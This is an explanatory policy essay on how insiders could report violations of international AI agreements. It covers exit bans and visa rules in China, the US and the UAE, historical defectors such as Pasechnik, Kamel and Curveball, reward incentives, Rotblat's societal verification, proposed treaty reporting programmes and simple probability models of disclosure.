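Researchers who can leave the country find it easier to resign, because their home government does not control employers abroad. They can also disclose information more safely, because the home government's police cannot easily arrest them in another country. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, flew to Hong Kong in 2013 to meet the journalists he was leaking mass surveillance documents to. The United States charged him and cancelled his passport, and he has lived in Russia ever since. If he had stayed at home in Hawaii, he would almost certainly have gone to prison.

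### Soviet scientists who had known secrets

In the 1970s many Soviet Jews applied to emigrate to Israel. Those the authorities turned down became known as "refuseniks". Officials often cited secrecy as the reason for refusing them.

Naum Meiman was a mathematician who had done bomb calculations with Lev Landau's group. His secret work ended in the mid-1950s. When he applied to leave some twenty years later, officials told him he still knew secrets. His wife Inna, who had cancer, was not allowed to go to the United States for treatment until January 1987, and she died there within weeks. Meiman left in 1988.

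Scientists who applied to leave the Soviet Union could lose their jobs even if they were refused permission to go. Alexander Lerner, a leading specialist in automatic control, lost his job after applying in 1971 and had to wait until 1988 to leave. Some refuseniks then became more outspoken because they had already lost their careers.

The policy also gave young scientists who hoped to emigrate a strong reason to avoid secret work. An exit restriction can therefore encourage people to turn a project down, while making it much harder for those who join to leave.

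### China's exit bans

China's new border regulation took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving.

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Police detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
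| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A central government department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| A breach of rules such as those on exporting technology, if it may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central government department | None stated |

Officials can also stop anyone who lies about the purpose of a trip. They must normally give a banned person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. But they need not tell the person anything if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so some people may learn of a ban only at the airport.

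The government says ordinary travellers have nothing to fear. According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), the internet regulator said the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity. The immigration authorities gave a similar assurance to a state-run newspaper. In Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), an unnamed professor at a police university says the third ground requires both a breach of the rules and a possible danger to security.

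That is probably enough to reassure a tourist, but it helps an AI engineer less because the disclosure itself might be the breach. Showing a foreign regulator how a dangerous model works could count as exporting technology without a licence, and officials need only find that it "may" endanger security. An engineer who spoke to a foreign journalist at a conference might fall under the second ground after coming home. HRIC, a group that campaigns for human rights in China, drew attention to the embassies and provincial officials who would judge what people had done abroad (HRIC, 2026).

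How officials will use these powers is still unclear. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders would know only once there were cases. The regulation partly formalises the existing practice of barring people from leaving China. In March, months before it took effect, the authorities reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, concluded that Article 4 gives such bans a clear legal basis.

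The professor in Global Times also objected that other countries restrict travel, and the comparison is partly fair. In 1981 the US Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents abroad. But Agee could challenge the decision in open court, and the United States does not require AI researchers to ask permission before they travel.

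### Permission to travel for leading AI staff

China reportedly requires some AI researchers to get official approval before going abroad, even if they have broken no rule. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported in May 2026 that the requirement applied to leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that officials chose people for their importance to the country, regardless of seniority or employer, and that those already notified included founders, researchers and executives.

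On 28 September Bloomberg reported, again citing unnamed sources, that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission as well, even for short trips. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg also said that this was not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered every restricted person's family.

The evidence for this practice is weaker than the evidence for the border regulation, whose text is public. Reuters could not immediately verify the May report, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026), and the ministry that Bloomberg asked did not reply. The official assurances are about the border regulation, so they do not settle whether this practice exists.

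If the reports are right, the approval requirement is a greater obstacle to insiders than exit bans are. An exit ban under Article 4 requires an alleged offence, whereas an official can refuse a trip because the researcher is valuable. The requirement's extension to families matters even when the researcher gets permission, because the authorities can put pressure on a spouse and child still in Beijing if the researcher speaks out from abroad.

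Bloomberg suggested that the restrictions might push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. This would repeat the Soviet effect. China would lose some people before they became important enough to need permission to leave, and fewer of those who stayed would have wanted to go.

### Sixty days in the United States

Democracies rarely stop researchers from leaving, but they often make foreign researchers' right to stay depend on a job. The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled foreign workers, requires an employer to sponsor it. When the job ends, the worker generally has up to 60 days, or until the authorised stay ends if that is sooner, to find another basis for staying. This grace period does not by itself allow the worker to take another job.

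The rule covers people who resign as well as those who are dismissed, according to Temple University's summary of official guidance. They can use the period to look for a new employer to sponsor them, apply for another kind of visa or prepare to go home. Officials may shorten it in individual cases, though the law firm Seyfarth says they have rarely done so.

On 11 September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed to abolish the grace period. Workers would then have to leave as soon as their jobs ended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration proposes axing grace period for H-1B visa holders* (2026). The department argues that a visa granted for a job should not outlast it. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, replied that the period lets companies hire people whom the government has already vetted. The proposal would also cover the O-1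 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which some AI researchers hold. *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026) asked the department to withdraw the proposal.

Suppose two engineers at the same company, one an American citizen and the other on an H-1B visa, object to the same training run. Both risk their salary and some equity, but the visa holder also risks losing a home and perhaps a child's place at school. A manager doesn't have to mention the visa for the engineer to think of it. Without a grace period, even an engineer whom rival companies were eager to hire might have to leave the country before one of them could file a visa petition.

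Congress has already reduced this dependence for some H-1B workers. Those who report breaches of the visa programme's rules may be allowed extra time to look for another job. Extending that exception to people who report dangers from AI would be a small change to the law and would protect the staff who now have the most to lose.

An H-1B engineer may have to leave the United States, but can then describe the danger from Toronto or London. A Chinese engineer barred from traveling abroad does not have that option, though they can keep their home.

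### Visas in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates can offer more generous visas than the United States, but its government tolerates much less criticism. The country's AI university and its Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models, recruit many researchers from abroad.

An ordinary foreign employee in Abu Dhabi has a residence permit sponsored by the employer, usually for two years. When the job ends, the employer cancels the permit, and the worker then has a grace period, which for some can last up to six months. But scientists and highly paid professionals can apply for a ten-year "golden visa", which needs no employer as sponsor, so a researcher who has one can resign and stay. On paper, this is far better for a researcher who wants to resign than an American H-1B visa.

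A researcher with a golden visa no longer depends on an employer but still depends on the state, which funds much of the country's AI research. Foreign workers cannot form a trade union or strike, and the cybercrime law punishes online posts that damage the state's reputation. The authorities can also deport foreigners or stop them from leaving. In May 2018 police at Dubai airport arrested Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student researching the country's security policy, as he was leaving. That November a court sentenced him to life in prison for spying, but the president pardoned him within a week, after British protests. A researcher from a less influential country could not count on the same outcome.

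### Vladimir Pasechnik and the Soviet biological weapons programme

People who get out can reveal dangers that satellites cannot detect. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad that appeared to do civilian research, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a business trip to France. He told British intelligence that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, far larger than Western governments had believed, and that it had worked on antibiotic-resistant plague. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning such weapons.

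Western officials had suspected a violation since 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. A weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory from outside, but Pasechnik could explain what the work was for. He also told investigators where to look, and Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, until he let their experts visit four sites in January 1991.

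The hosts denied everything. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, the same year that Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, reached the United States and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. Pasechnik's disclosure was accurate and important, but it took more than two years and the collapse of the Soviet Union to get an admission. Even then, Russia's military laboratories stayed closed to foreign inspectors.

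Pasechnik could defect because the Soviet state let him travel. Requiring approval for foreign trips is meant to prevent just this kind of loss.

### Hussein Kamel and the documents on the chicken farm

Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995, apparently because of a feud within the ruling family rather than out of conscience.

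Without waiting to hear what Hussein Kamel would tell United Nations inspectors, the Iraqi government accused him of hiding information from everyone and led the inspectors to his chicken farm, where they found more than half a million pages of documents on the weapons programmes. Iraq had admitted making biological agents only the month before, and had denied putting them in weapons. It now conceded that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with them, and had begun a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb in 1990.

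A defector can therefore prompt disclosures before he says anything, if the government believes he knows what it is hiding. The documents were also better evidence than his testimony, because inspectors could compare them with one another and with equipment on the ground.

Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 war. Searches after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles, which suggests that he was broadly right. Before the invasion, American officials cited his defection as proof that Iraq deceived inspectors, but mostly left out his claim that the weapons had been destroyed. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after the government promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

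### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, reached Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped Iraq build biological weapons laboratories on trucks. The Germans passed his reports to American military intelligence under the code name Curveball. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003 as part of the case for war.

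The laboratories did not exist. The Germans did not let the CIA question al-Janabi until 2004, a year after the invasion. He claimed to know about events at a site where he had worked, but he had lost his job there years before some of them were supposed to have happened. When UN inspectors visited the site shortly after Powell's speech, they found a wall blocking the route that trucks were supposed to use. Al-Janabi admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up, and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam's government.

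Some officials had doubted Curveball's account of mobile biological weapons laboratories before the Iraq war. Others were reassured by further sources who seemed to confirm it. American military intelligence had already identified one of those sources as a fabricator, but that source's claims continued to circulate. The account was also unusually hard to disprove, because a laboratory on a truck, unlike one at a fixed site, could have been elsewhere when inspectors came.

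### Why rewards bring in false reports too

Offers of asylum or money attract people who know about a real danger but are afraid to report it, as well as people who know nothing and have a reason to invent something. Suppose that 10 people know of a real danger and 1,000 others could make up a plausible story. Without a reward, one person from each group comes forward. With a reward, four people come forward from the first group and ten from the second.

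| Situation | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Reward | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Reward, with a check that passes 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones | 3.6 | 1 | 78% |

The reward quadruples the number of true reports but makes each report less trustworthy. It is clearly worth having if there is a decent way to check them. Otherwise it may do harm, especially if the recipients already want to believe the reports.

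An agency can hold back money until it has confirmed a report, but a person in danger needs protection before then. Ordinary refugee law reduces the temptation to lie about weapons because protection depends on a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as political opinion, not on the value of the applicant's information. This helps only some insiders, because a Chinese engineer whom prosecutors accuse of stealing trade secrets would have to show that the case was really political, and would usually have to leave China before applying.

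The United States has another route, under a 1949 law that lets the government admit up to 100 people a year, including relatives, in the interest of national security or intelligence work. It can help someone who doesn't qualify as a refugee. But admission depends on being useful to the government, so applicants have more reason to exaggerate. If proposed AI treaties offer whistleblowers asylum, negotiators will also have to choose whether to base protection on the risk whistleblowers face or the information they can provide.

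### Foreign tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known reward programme open to foreigners. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They can live anywhere, and can stay anonymous by reporting through an American lawyer. In 2014 the SEC awarded more than $30 million to someone living abroad.

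In the year to September 2013, the SEC received about 50 tips from China, out of some 400 from abroad and 3,200 in all. That is a small number for so large a country, though many Chinese companies have no connection with American markets. The count does not show how many of the tips were accurate.

The SEC pays only for results, so a false tip earns nothing, but it can still waste investigators' time. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received roughly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

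The programme is much better at paying foreigners than at protecting them. Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer for the German company Siemens, said he had lost his job after objecting to suspected bribery in China and North Korea. In 2014 an American appeals court dismissed his case because the law's ban on retaliation did not apply to events that happened almost entirely abroad. Since 2020 Chinese law has forbidden anyone to give foreign regulators documents about securities business without official approval, so a tip from Shanghai that includes such documents may itself be illegal.

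The SEC's whistleblower programme covers AI only where American securities law applies. An engineer at Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, could report that the company had misled investors about a dangerous model, but an engineer at DeepSeek, which is privately owned, would probably have nothing the SEC could act on. Employees of foreign governments and their agencies cannot receive awards, which rules out most staff at state laboratories.

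## Insider reporting as a check on international AI agreements

Reward programmes such as the SEC's operate without the consent of the whistleblower's own government, so they can't stop that government from punishing the whistleblower. A treaty might offer that protection if governments that agreed to limit AI development also promised to let their citizens report violations to foreign inspectors.

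### From "inspection by the people" to societal verification

The idea of relying on insiders to report violations of international agreements comes from the disarmament debates of the 1950s. The people who build and guard a bomb know it exists, even though their government may be able to hide it from foreign inspectors. Lewis Bohn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote a memorandum about the idea in 1956, and a 1958 book edited by Seymour Melman included a chapter on it called "Inspection by the People".

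Bohn wanted every participating government to make it a crime to break the agreement or to keep a violation secret from the inspectors, and to publicise these laws. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, in *World Peace Through World Law*, drafted a clause that obliged anyone who knew of a violation to report it to a United Nations inspection service. It forbade governments to penalise informants, and provided for rewards and for asylum for informants and their families. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and would get back if the information proved false.

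Interest in the idea faded as the Cold War intensified, but Rotblat, the physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1944, took it up again after the Cold War ended. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) argued that states generally accept checks that are 90 to 95% effective for conventional weapons, but that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need almost perfect checks, because a state that secretly kept a few bombs could blackmail the others. He doubted that technology alone could achieve this. He wanted citizens to report violations and scientists to form watchdog groups that would notice when specialists changed jobs or stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had noticed that nuclear specialists were no longer publishing in scientific journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

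Rotblat's evidence that people would report their own governments was a 1958 opinion poll in six countries. At least half of the respondents in each country said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Scientists and engineers were more willing to report than other people (84% versus 69%), but they made up only about 1.5% of the sample. All six countries were democracies, and respondents risked nothing by saying they would report.

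He knew that most people expected such a system to fail in a dictatorship, and he used Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his example. He argued that if Iraq refused to sign the treaty, it would reveal its intentions and face sanctions. If it signed, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

### A reporting programme for AI laboratories

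*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adapts this approach to governments that do not trust each other but want to check each other's AI projects. The developer first declares its activities, such as which models it is training and how much computing power it is using. Its staff can then contradict the declaration through the reporting programme.

The developer regularly sends relevant employees to a building that the inspectors have secured, perhaps an office near the laboratory. If they all visit and stay for the same length of time, a visit does not mark anyone as an informer. Encrypted messages would be less safe, because encryption does not protect an employee if the government has compromised their computer or a camera can record their screen.

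At the office, employees read the declarations about their own work. The developer could put these on a personal computer and have one representative from each side supervise its use, with the screen turned away from both. The inspectors would take only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files, to confirm that they and the employees had seen the same declarations. An engineer who knows of no violation might still notice that a training run used far more chips than the developer declared.

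The employees then answer questions that both sides have agreed on in advance. They may describe a violation in general terms and suggest what to investigate, but may not hand over models, data or code. Because the developer knows which questions are allowed, its staff can alert the company if the inspectors start trying to learn trade secrets.

A dishonest developer could send impostors in place of its real employees. Inspectors could compare the visitors with publication records and test whether they know what their jobs require. Any impostors could also report the deception themselves. Having everyone visit would be impractical at the largest suppliers, such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

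The programme would reach well beyond AI researchers. A secret data centre needs builders, maintenance staff, chip suppliers and accountants. Fooling the devices that monitor AI chips may also require hardware security experts, who are scarce. One academic in the field estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and said that the few groups that are very good at attacking hardware all know each other. Inspectors might be able to offer most of these experts a chance to report.

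According to the paper, such a programme probably would not defeat a government that had put real effort into secrecy and loyalty. Automation would also leave fewer people to report violations. The paper suggests training the AI systems that do the engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone would then have to remove that behaviour before the government could cheat, and that person could become a whistleblower.

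### Protection in the draft agreements

The proposals differ in what they ask of insiders and what they offer in return.

| Proposal | What insiders may report | How they report it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Sohn's disarmament plan | Any violation, as a duty | To a UN inspection service | No penalties; rewards; asylum for the family too |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Violations within agreed limits | On routine visits to a secure office | Anonymity; possibly rewards and asylum |
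| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Violations of the agreement | Through channels that resist state surveillance | Asylum guarantees |
| Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Violations, and other activities that seriously risk human extinction | Through confidential international and national channels | No retaliation; asylum and safe travel for the family too |

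*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses whistleblowing only briefly, but says inspectors should interview staff in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety. It also says human sources have an advantage over most technical checks, such as power meters, because employees can judge whether a developer is keeping a loosely worded safety promise.

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its whistleblower article protects suppliers and public officials as well as researchers, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would limit a protected report. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the treaty. The article also forbids governments from restricting whistleblowers' movements and requires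 them to provide safe-conduct travel documents. These provisions matter because whistleblowers who cannot leave the country cannot use an offer of asylum. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect informants from their own governments.

Other parts of the draft undermine this protection. The treaty's technical body would have to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it received, unfiltered. It would also have to protect whistleblowers' identities, but the draft does not specify which duty comes first. A Chinese or American engineer's report could therefore reach the engineer's own government with enough detail to identify its author.

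The draft also makes it hard to act on a report. Inspecting a suspected site would require consensus on an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by allowing an inspection unless three-quarters of its council vote against it. A council of two would need a different rule, such as letting either member order an inspection of the other.

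### The chance that somebody reports

The earlier example of 200 employees reading a risk report used a formula that also applies here:

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

where N is the number of people who know of a violation and p is each person's chance of reporting it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The table uses that number and a much smaller team. The values of p are assumptions.

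| People who know (N) | Chance that each reports (p) | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 287 | 1% | 94% |
| 287 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

A government that planned to cheat could lower each person's chance of reporting (p) by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, and could lower the number of people who know about the violation (N) by dividing the work into compartments. A large team does not make up for members who are afraid to report. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5, and if each had a 0.01% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be only about 5%.

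Nobody knows the value of p. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated it from three secrets that had come out: the National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed, the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors withheld treatment from black men with syphilis, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 4 to about 245 in a million per person each year. For a group of 287 people, that gives a chance of exposure between about 0.1% and 7% a year.

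Critics identified problems that bias the estimate in opposite directions. Grimes used only secrets that came out, so he probably overestimated how often people reveal them. But for his lowest figure, he assumed that about 30,000 people, roughly the NSA's whole workforce, knew about the surveillance. If only 300 had known, that figure would be about a hundred times higher. The people in his cases also had no foreign inspectors to talk to and no promise of asylum. His numbers are therefore a poor guide to insider reporting under a treaty, though they are a good reason not to simply assume a 1% chance.

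The formula also assumes that people decide independently. Suppose that in half of secret projects the staff are so loyal or frightened that nobody would ever report, and that in the other half each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of a report from a project with 287 people falls from 94% to about 50%. Adding more people hardly raises that chance, because in half of the projects nobody will report.

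Inspectors will usually hear nothing from insiders and will have to decide how much that should reassure them. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a rival is cheating, and assume that nobody makes false reports. If cheating would produce a report 94% of the time, silence should lower their estimate to about 1.5%. If it would produce one only 18% of the time, silence should lower their estimate only to about 17%. A government that keeps the agreement therefore benefits from letting its staff talk freely, because otherwise their silence is weak evidence that it is complying.

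### Interviews with Iraqi scientists

The closest real test was in Iraq, ten years after Rotblat used that country as his hard case. In November 2002 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which gave weapons inspectors private access to anyone they wanted to interview. According to CBS News' *Text Of U.N. Iraq Resolution*, the inspectors could choose where and how to hold the interviews, keep Iraqi officials out of the room, and help interviewees and their families travel abroad for them.

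Two organisations carried out the inspections, which began on 27 November. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for nuclear work. By late January UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews and had not held any, according to a joint statement published by the IAEA (2003). One man came to the hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on having a witness.

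The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* says that Iraq had reportedly been discouraging scientists from speaking in private but relented by mid-February. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* describes interviews of two and a half to four hours with no Iraqi witness present. Other attempts still failed. UN News' *As UN inspections continue, proposed interviews with 2 more Iraqis fall through* (2003) reported that a biologist and a missile expert kept their appointments but rejected the inspectors' terms. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* counts 14 private interviews out of 54 requested by the time the inspectors left on 18 March.

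The IAEA interviewed 17 people. They first refused to speak without an Iraqi observer, then agreed to come alone but asked the inspectors to tape the conversation. Only two spoke in private without a tape, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. A tape could protect scientists by proving to the government that they had revealed nothing, but it also made a secret report impossible. The IAEA still found most of the interviews a significant help in understanding Iraq's nuclear capabilities.

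Apparently no Iraqi scientists went abroad to be interviewed. In January the government had "effectively" ruled this out, according to a Washington Post report cited in *IRAQI SCIENTISTS STAYING PUT* (2003). TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* described a plan to interview scientists in Cyprus, accompanied by their families. But on 7 March Blix still only intended to request such interviews. He told the Security Council, in remarks carried by CNN (2003), that it was difficult to rule out undue influence inside Iraq. The IAEA settled terms for interviews abroad, but the inspectors left before they could use them.

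With more time, some scientists might have accepted the inspectors' invitations to leave, but the government could still have punished the relatives and friends who stayed behind. Because the inspectors invited people individually, accepting could also look like betrayal. Routine visits by a laboratory's whole staff would avoid that problem. The draft superintelligence treaty risks repeating the problem because it lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews, supposedly to prevent misconduct.

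Iraq turned out to have no weapons stockpiles for its scientists to reveal, so the low number of interviews does not show that they would have hidden a violation. A frightened scientist who truthfully denied that the weapons existed sounded much like one who was lying. Iraq said it had destroyed the weapons and had no documents to prove it, which made testimony from the people who had done the work especially valuable. The inspectors received some of their names, including those of people involved in destroying anthrax, but had to leave before interviewing them.

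Iraq is also an imperfect model for an AI treaty. It accepted inspections after losing a war, and by 2003 it faced an invasion. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* warns that many of its lessons may not apply elsewhere. It notes that inspections went smoothly in South Africa and Libya, which had admitted to past weapons programmes and invited inspectors in. The United States and China would have to agree to inspections voluntarily, and either could later refuse to co-operate without fearing an invasion.

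### Disloyalty and spying

Many people would feel disloyal reporting their own country to foreigners. Rotblat replied that people already belong to groups of different sizes, such as a family and a nation, and could learn to feel loyal to humanity as well. He also thought the stigma would disappear if national law required people to report. That is plausible where people believe their government intends to keep the agreement, but much less so where they suspect that officials would secretly punish anyone who obeyed the law.

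Both governments would at least have to exempt such reports from their secrecy laws. Bohn's proposal to punish silence goes too far. It would threaten frightened employees with prison whether they spoke or not, so they would be safer with a right to report than a duty to do so.

Rewards make the loyalty problem worse. Scher and colleagues left money out of their draft's specific protections, noting that payments might look like paying citizens to defect. Rotblat also worried that rewards would encourage false reports, a danger Curveball later illustrated. He wanted inspectors to ignore anonymous reports. This would keep out many hoaxes but also exclude the insiders with the most to fear. Inspectors could instead accept anonymous reports and act on them only when they found independent evidence.

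Governments would also worry about espionage, because an office where foreign officials regularly meet a laboratory's researchers would be a good place to recruit spies. Iraq complained in the 1990s that UN inspectors were gathering intelligence, and UNMOVIC acknowledged a strong perception that the United States had compromised its predecessor's independence. Agreed questions and a ban on transferring files would limit what employees could reveal during a visit, but inspectors could still notice who seemed unhappy or short of money and might therefore be easier to recruit.

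A cheating government could also misuse the channel by having loyal employees make false reports. Rotblat feared that many such hoaxes could discredit the system. Scher's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so a government could try to use up its rival's inspections on harmless sites before starting the real violation elsewhere.

### The more open country

The hardest objection for American negotiators may be that insiders would expose American violations more often than Chinese ones. If American staff each had a 1% chance of reporting a violation and Chinese staff a 0.01% chance, a project with 287 people would be 94% likely to produce a report in the United States and 3% likely in China. The treaty would then restrain the United States more than China, even though both countries had accepted the same rules.

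Some of this imbalance exists even without a treaty, since American insiders can already talk to journalists more safely than Chinese insiders can. Regular private meetings with inspectors might therefore add more in China, where insiders have fewer other ways to speak. The United States would also gain if China could trust its promises, because China would then have more reason to keep an agreement. Staff on a secret American project could go to prison for talking, so their value of p might be closer to China's than the example assumes.

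These replies only partly solve the problem. If Chinese insiders remained too frightened to report, the United States would need other evidence that China was complying.

### Pairing reports with technical checks

Technical checks could provide some of that evidence, because a device that monitors AI chips works even if insiders are afraid to report. Suppose such checks catch 90% of violations. If insiders independently report 18% of violations, the two methods together miss about 8%, compared with about 0.6% if insiders report 94%. Frightened insiders therefore add little, and the inspecting country would have to rely mainly on its devices.

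Technical monitoring and insider reporting may strengthen each other. A government that wants to fool monitoring devices might need people to tamper with chips, alter their design or build a data centre underground, and each additional person is a potential whistleblower. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that many of the technical methods need substantial research before they could resist a determined government. Reporting programmes could start sooner, so an early treaty might have to rely on them more than its negotiators would like.

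Inspections and insider reporting both work best against large projects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that research into a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Such a project would have no large data centre for inspectors to find, and perhaps nobody willing to report it.
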